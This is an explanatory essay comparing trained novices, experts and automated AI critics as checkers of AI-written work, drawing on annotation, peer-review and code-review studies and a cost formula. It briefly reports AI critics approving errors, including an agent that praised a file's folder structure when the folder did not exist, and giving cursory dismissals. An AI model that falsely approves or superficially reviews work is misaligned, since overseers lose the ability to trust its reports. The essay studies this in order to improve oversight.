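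In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), students and crowd workers labelled opinions in German restaurant reviews. They received written guidelines and a short video, but no practice with feedback. In the simpler task, they identified the topic of each opinion, such as food or service, and whether it was positive or negative. In the harder task, they also marked the words that named the thing being judged. The table shows how closely people in each group agreed with one another, measured by F1.

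| | Simpler task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Crowd workers | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Students | 0.63 | 0.51 |

The gaps are approximate because the experts labelled different sentences from the others, and the scores measure agreement rather than accuracy. The students' low score on the simpler task was largely due to two people who misread the guidelines and labelled topics as neutral when the review hadn't mentioned them. Agreement was about 0.5 in two of the students' five batches and 0.82 to 0.85 in the others. A few practice items with feedback would probably have caught the misreading.

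On the harder task, the experts' agreement rose from 0.63 in the first batch to 0.77 in the last as they discussed their disagreements and improved the guidelines. The students and crowd workers had no such discussions, so the experts' prior knowledge doesn't explain the whole gap.

Donhauser and colleagues also trained AI models on experts', students' and crowd workers' labels for the same 1,000 sentences and tested the models against expert answers. With one of the strongest models, scores on the simpler task were about 0.86 for all three groups. On the harder task, they were 0.71 with experts' labels, 0.69 with students' and 0.65 with crowd workers'. The students' and crowd workers' labels were majority votes among three people, which removes many individual mistakes that would remain in a single novice reviewer's work.

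### Judging empathy

Crowd workers also fell well short of experts in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025). Three communication experts, crowd workers and Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. The 21 rating questions included how far the helper had validated the other person's emotions.

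Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The median was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the model and the experts, and 0.33 between the crowd workers and the experts. (Their discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd workers, but their detailed results fit 0.33.)

The crowd workers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. For example, one helper wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through, but one crowd worker thought it validated the person's emotions.

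Most of these crowd workers had little or no training. The exception was a group of eight who had rated an earlier set of conversations, called EPITOME, after up to an hour of training with feedback. Kumar and colleagues say that training did not remove the gap, but the evidence is mixed:

| EPITOME question | Trained crowd workers and experts | Pairs of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply express warmth or concern? | 0.70 | 0.35 to 0.56 |
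| Does it explore the person's experiences? | 0.51 | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| Does it show understanding? | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.62 |

The trained workers clearly trailed the experts only on the second question. They had a small advantage because the researchers compared them with the middle of the three experts' ratings, which is steadier than one expert's. Their median agreement with the experts was 0.51, compared with medians of 0.19 to 0.35 for the other three sets of conversations. Training might explain the higher agreement, but so might differences in the questions and conversations.

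### What short training seems to leave out

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) provides direct evidence that short preparation can give people a shared set of rules. The three researchers, all doctoral students trained in political science, classified texts using written rules. For one task, their agreement was only about 0.27 on a kappa-like scale. They added clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, classified the same texts again, and reached 0.64. Some of that rise may have come from working on the rules and having seen the texts before, rather than from the written rules themselves.

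Nakamura and colleagues gave 165 crowd workers the same clear rules as the three researchers, but the workers still consistently agreed with the researchers less than the researchers agreed with one another. The crowd workers may have been less attentive, less knowledgeable or both.

Training can also teach people to follow a procedure, as in Zhang and colleagues' debugging experiment, and to recognise a familiar kind of error. The hip-fracture trainees learned from examples alone to recognise fractures. But Chen and colleagues point out that the training covered only the first glance at an image and the search for something abnormal. Deciding what an abnormality means requires an understanding of disease, which the trainees did not study.

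The claim that short training fails to supply this kind of knowledge is an inference, not a finding. It fits the results of the Estonian students who rejected wrong answers but usually couldn't solve the puzzles themselves. But none of the comparisons with experts tested errors that take specialist knowledge to catch separately from errors that a rule or procedure can expose.

In most of the text studies, the non-experts also already had much of the knowledge they needed for the task. The assessors in the translation study knew both languages, and anyone who reads German can understand a restaurant review. A sales manager checking a statistical analysis starts with much less of the necessary knowledge. The gap to experts may therefore be wider for specialist AI output, and a short course may close less of it.

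A trial could test this by giving untrained novices, trained novices and experts the same AI-written reports containing two kinds of error. A taught procedure could expose the first kind, such as invented references and wrong totals. Catching the second kind, such as an unsuitable statistical method, would require knowledge of the field. If the inference is right, training would close much of the gap to experts for the first kind but little of it for the second.

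### How good are the experts?

A novice who closed the whole gap would still be unreliable, because experts miss many errors too. Dong and colleagues found that the experts who reviewed EduPanel's scores caught only 44% of the planted errors, and even trained BMJ reviewers missed nearly two-thirds of the errors planted for them. In the translation study, each translator missed more than half of the errors that another translator had marked. Some of those marks were matters of taste, but the translators also missed about a third of the serious errors.

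When experts write the answer key, a novice who finds an error they missed can lose marks for a false alarm, so the test can't show that a novice did better than the experts. Planting errors in the work avoids part of this problem.

The empathy study shows how much the choice of standard can matter. Six of its questions asked how a reply would make the person with the problem feel, and those people had rated their own feelings. The crowd workers' ratings agreed with these self-ratings better than the experts' ratings did (0.33 compared with 0.11). For a question about someone's feelings, that person's own answer seems at least as good a standard as an expert's, although Kumar and colleagues suggest that both the crowd workers and the people with the problem may have been too generous.

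It also matters who counts as an expert. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested people on whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for other crowd workers. Local students with a background in English scored 80.8%, although English was not their first language. The paper's explanation is that the recruitment website's question about expertise did not make clear that it meant linguistics. A trial that used the self-described experts as its standard would have found no gap for training to close.

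## When is it better to use experts or automated critics than to train reviewers?

A novice who misses half the errors may be good enough for internal memos but not for drug doses. The alternatives to training novices are to pay experts or to use an automated critic, which is an AI system that looks for errors in another system's output. An employer can compare them by estimating what each costs per item, including the damage from errors that get through:

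expected cost per item = p(1 − H)L + (1 − p)F·k + r

Here p is prevalence (the share of faulty items), H is the hit rate, and F is the false-alarm rate. L is the loss from a missed error, k is the cost of a false alarm, and r is the cost of the review.

### A worked example

Suppose 5% of a company's AI-written reports are faulty and each false alarm wastes $20 of somebody's time. The other figures are also invented.

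| Reviewer | H | F | r | Expected cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | $0 | 0.05L |
| Trained novice | 50% | 10% | $5 | 0.025L + $6.90 |
| Expert | 70% | 5% | $30 | 0.015L + $30.95 |

Expert review costs less than novice review when a missed error costs more than about $2,400. If a missed error costs $10,000, the expert costs $181 per report and the novice $257. If it costs $1,000, the expert costs $46 and the novice about $32. Below about $280, it is cheapest not to review the reports at all.

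These thresholds rise as AI systems improve. If only 1% of reports were faulty, the expert would be worth the extra money only when a missed error cost more than about $12,000, and the novice only when it cost more than about $1,400. The real thresholds would probably be higher, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

The formula treats all missed errors as equally costly, so an employer who knows the hit rate for serious errors should use that instead of the overall rate. It may be higher, as it was for the translators in Popov and colleagues' study.

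It also assumes that somebody corrects every error the reviewer flags, which a novice may be unable to do. If the novice in the example had to pass every flagged report to an expert, the expert would review 12% of reports. At $30 each, this would add $3.60 to the average cost.

### When training pays for itself

Suppose a course raised the novice's hit rate from 40% to 50% and left false alarms unchanged. With L at $1,000, the course would save $5 per report (5% × 10% × $1,000). If it cost $500 per person, including working time, it would pay for itself after 100 reports, or five weeks for someone who reviews 20 a week.

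Recovering the cost of the course takes longer if the skill fades. If half the gain disappeared every eight weeks, that reviewer would recover the cost in six or seven weeks, and the course would eventually save about $1,150. For someone who reviewed only five reports a week, the course would never save more than about $290, so it would lose money. The BMJ reviewers kept more than half of their advantage for about six months, so real gains may fade more slowly. But for people who review AI output only occasionally, sending the important items to an expert may well be cheaper.

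Even the hypothetical course A, which only made people more suspicious, would save money if a missed error cost more than about $230. But telling people to flag more might have the same effect for free.

### How good are automated critics?

Automated critics are very cheap. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviewed all 22,977 papers in the full review stage of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, in less than a day and at a cost of under $1 per paper. With r that low, a critic's usefulness depends on how many real errors it catches and how many false ones it reports.

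In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to criticise AI-written code. These critics caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

To test the AAAI system, Biswas and colleagues used an AI model to plant 783 errors in published papers, one at a time. The system found 64% of them, while a model given a single prompt to review the paper found 43%. The test included no unaltered papers, so it didn't measure the false-alarm rate. Real mistakes may be harder to find than planted ones, as *Beyond Imitation* reported for other AI reviewing systems.

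The conference's human reviewers saw the AI reviews alongside their own. Of those who answered a survey, 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed comparison in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They collected the published human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and had three AI models review the same manuscripts. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from both sets of reviews.

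| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The AI models made more false criticisms than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of their criticisms were useful. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human reviewer was statistically significant.

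The comparison may favour the AI models. The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged about nine. A reviewer limited to five points can leave out the weakest ones, although Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a handicap. The researchers also told the models, but not the human reviewers, to support each point with quotations.

According to the scientists' comments, the models' most common mistake was treating something normal in the field as a flaw. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing details that researchers at CERN normally keep internal. The models also reported information as missing when the paper contained it. But they read the code submitted with the papers, which one scientist admitted rarely having time to do.

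The study can't be used to calculate a hit rate for the formula because nobody knew how many errors the papers contained. But the AI and human reviewers often noticed different things. About a quarter of the AI models' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82% of those were correct.

### What critics miss

Automated critics do much worse when they have to know what a particular project needs. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied changes to agent instruction files, which tell AI coding agents how to behave in a software project. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 valid concerns about these changes, such as a missing, outdated or unnecessary rule. Three AI coding agents reviewed the same changes with access to the whole project. Each raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the human reviewers' concerns, and together they raised 6.9%.

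Those figures probably understate what the agents could do. Yang and colleagues used each product's built-in review command, and nearly a third of one agent's reviews were very short dismissals. Telling the agents what to look for might have helped them, as it helped the developers in Braz and colleagues' experiment. For ordinary code, Yang and colleagues cite tests in which AI tools found between 20% and 77% of known problems. Still, an agent can't easily detect that a team has abandoned a rule if nobody wrote that down. An outside expert might not know it either, so it's best to send such files to someone who works on the project.

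Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, asked what a weak reviewer needs to check a stronger system's work. They had six AI models, most of them small or old, review code changes by GPT-5.4. Of the 122 changes in the main test, 90 were faulty.

GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of the faulty changes and 62% of the sound ones when given organised but unverified notes about what might be missing. It judged every change correctly when given the results of the projects' official tests. But the same tests had determined which changes counted as faulty, so this shows only that the model could use the answer when given it. One of the larger models still rejected 47% of the sound changes.

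Reviewers rarely have a ready-made test for new work. Guo and colleagues therefore built a system that wrote its own tests and passed unresolved cases to a small model. It caught 76% of the faulty changes but also rejected 66% of the sound ones. Only 30% of the changes that passed one of these tests were sound, barely more than the 26% of all changes that were. A novice reviewer faces much the same problem, because a decisive test makes the decision easy but someone has to devise it.

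*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured hit and false-alarm rates for a critic that can read the same work several times and flags it if any reading finds a serious fault. The d′ values in the table are calculated from these rates.

| Work under review | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs, eight readings (Dong) | 30% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Scientific code, one reading (Dong) | 62% | 20% | 1.15 |
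| Scientific code, eight readings (Dong) | 73% | 36% | 0.97 |
| Code changes by GPT-5.4 (Guo and colleagues) | 76% | 66% | 0.29 |

The faults in the short programs were especially hard to find because every program had already passed some tests. Extra readings caught more faults but also raised more false alarms, so on scientific code they mostly lowered the threshold for reporting a fault.

The wording of the task also affected the results. When Dong described the whole scientific problem instead of the one step the code was meant to carry out, eight readings flagged 88% of the faulty code and 69% of the correct code, a d′ of about 0.67. For the short programs, adding one sentence that told the critic to look for what the visible tests did not cover raised the number of faulty programs it flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56, but may also have increased false alarms.

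Automated critics are improving with newer models. With four readings each, GPT-6 Astra found 11.5 percentage points more of the faulty short programs than the critic's usual model, with about the same false-alarm rate. The other studies used older models, so an employer should test a current one before ruling out automated critics.

### Does AI help make novices better checkers?

An AI system could help the novice check instead of replacing the novice. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-choice questions on surgery, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received AI-written questions to research, meant to help them find out whether the answer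 was right.

The lists didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people who didn't. One reason may be that experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

More worryingly, neither group did better than GPT-4 alone. The researchers paid $17.50 per question for 20 minutes of checking, and participants would have done just as well by accepting every answer. Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. They may have found support for some detail and taken it as support for the conclusion.

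Ten other people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen the AI's answers. Ten people is too small a sample to be sure, but the result suggests that capable reviewers should form their own view before they see the AI's. It also gives employers a further reason to test reviewers and keep the best.

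In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people discussed questions with a chatbot, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but it seemed to help when the chatbot's original answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs another test. A critic that argues against an answer may be more useful to a novice than one that suggests things to look up.

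Help from AI could also leave people less able to check work without it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, tested this at MIT. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They discussed the items with a chatbot, judged them again, and then judged new items on their own.

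Accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher after the discussion than before it. But when people judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. They became worse at spotting fake items, while their accuracy on real ones hardly changed.

Rani and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have weakened people's own ability, but there is little evidence of lasting harm. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people had used the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points, which was not statistically significant. The larger fall may therefore reflect tiredness or a short-lived habit of relying on the chatbot. The study also had no group that did the task without a chatbot, and the fake items in the last session may have been harder.

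The study gives better evidence that the help taught people little, because they showed no improvement when working alone. Yet 18 of the 67 were doubtful about the chatbot at first but later said it had taught them to recognise false information. The 21-point gain is also higher than a real chatbot would achieve, since the researchers had removed in advance the six items that the chatbot misjudged. People can improve their scores by agreeing with an AI helper that is nearly always right.

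Help may work better if it only shows people where to look. Frames around suspicious objects, for example, helped students search X-ray images of bags. The trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, a follow-up to the one in which flawed advice misled trained doctors, applies a similar idea to diagnosis, with colour-coded warnings from three AI models. These could direct a doctor's attention to the doubtful cases. But if the three models tend to make the same mistakes as the one giving the advice, the doctor will get no warning about those mistakes.

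### Combining people and critics

The formula can also compare combinations. Suppose a critic costs $1 per report and has the rates Dong found for one reading of scientific code (62% hits and 20% false alarms). The novice and expert are the same as in the earlier example, 5% of reports are faulty, and a missed error costs $2,000. The table shows the expected cost per report when false alarms are cheap and when they are expensive.

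| Arrangement | False alarm costs $20 | False alarm costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $100 | $100 |
| Trained novice alone | $57 | $103 |
| Expert alone | $61 | $84 |
| Critic alone | $43 | $133 |
| Critic, then a novice reviews what it passed | $29 | $156 |
| Critic, then an expert reviews what it flagged | $65 | $69 |

If false alarms do little harm, it is best for the novice to look for errors the critic missed and for the company to act on a flag from either. Together they catch 81% of the errors but also flag 28% of the sound reports. If false alarms do a lot of harm, it is better to act only when an expert confirms the critic's flag. That almost eliminates false alarms but catches only 43% of the errors.

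The result changes with a weaker critic. At the rates Dong found for short programs (a 30% hit rate and a 16% false-alarm rate), using the critic alone would cost $74 per report even if false alarms cost little, which is more than using either the novice or the expert. Employers therefore need to know a critic's hit and false-alarm rates on their own kind of work.

The table is also based on the assumption that people and critics miss errors independently of each other. If both miss the same subtle errors, a critic and a novice together will catch fewer than 81%. Dong's test on 140 faulty data sets provides some evidence that different methods complement each other well. A rule-based program found 92 of the data sets, an AI critic found 65, and together they found 112, close to the 114 expected if their misses were independent. But both methods were automated, and a novice who knows that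 a critic has passed a report may check it less carefully.

Errors would also become rarer for the novice, since only about 2.5% of the reports left after the critic removed those it flagged would be faulty, half the original rate. Planting errors in some of the remaining reports might keep the novice alert, but only to the kinds of error planted.

A good critic also makes general training less valuable. In the example, raising the novice's hit rate by ten percentage points saves $10 per report when the novice works alone, but about $4 when the critic checks the report first. Training would be worth more if it focused on errors the critic tends to miss, such as an omitted step or an assumption that doesn't suit the project.

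Employers can also assign reports to reviewers by subject, before anyone has looked for errors. Reports where a mistake would be very costly can go straight to an expert. If a missed error costs $100,000, the expected loss is still $1,500 per report after the expert in the example has reviewed it, so a second expert would be worth the extra $30 if the two experts' misses were at all independent. Yang and colleagues propose a similar division for instruction files, in which an AI system fixes broken links and formatting but asks a maintainer whether a rule is necessary.

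### Who checks the critic?

An automated critic can approve an error as confidently as it reports one. One instruction file that Yang and colleagues studied referred to a nonexistent folder, yet an AI agent praised the file for its correct folder structure. A novice who relied on that review would have been worse off than one without a review.

A second AI critic may repeat the first one's judgments. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers, about 21% of the pairs from two AI models made the same point, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two people. This is partly because the AI models made fewer criticisms, which raises the share of matching pairs. Even so, a second AI critic probably adds less than a person would.

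Using a critic from a different company than the model being checked might help. The system Dong tested doesn't allow a model to check work by a model from the same company. When Dong overrode this rule, a critic from the same company as the model that wrote the programs blocked about 4% of the faulty programs and 3% of the correct ones, while the usual critic blocked 30% and 16%. When Dong counted every criticism, including minor ones, the same-company critic flagged more of both the faulty and the correct programs than the usual critic did. Much of the difference therefore came from how readily each model called a fault serious, and the test doesn't show that models judge work from their own company more leniently.

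Ordinary programs can check some things more reliably than a model can. In another of Dong's tests, a program compared the numbers in research reports with the files they came from. It flagged all 49 reports that contradicted their files, but none of the 25 whose files contained the same false result. The AI critic flagged 23 of those 25. Employers can use a program to check totals, units and references, and a critic or a person to judge whether the result makes sense.

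An expert still has to measure how often the critic is wrong. In the example, having an expert review 200 of the reports the critic passed would cost $6,000 and find only three or four errors. Planting known errors is a cheaper way to estimate the share of errors the critic catches, though the test should also include some natural errors and sound reports.

The expert's answers need checking as well. When Dong examined the critic's flags on supposedly faultless reports and data, some were real faults that Dong had introduced by accident. Yang and colleagues say that two AI agents invented a fact when they called Java 25 the latest long-term-support version of the programming language. But Java 25 is such a version, released in September 2025, so the agents may only have applied newer information to an older file.

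Experts' time may therefore be best spent on reports where an error would do the most harm and on testing how far to rely on everyone else. The same set of faulty and sound reports can be used to test novices before and after training, compare them with an automated critic, and check whether a new model changes which option is better.
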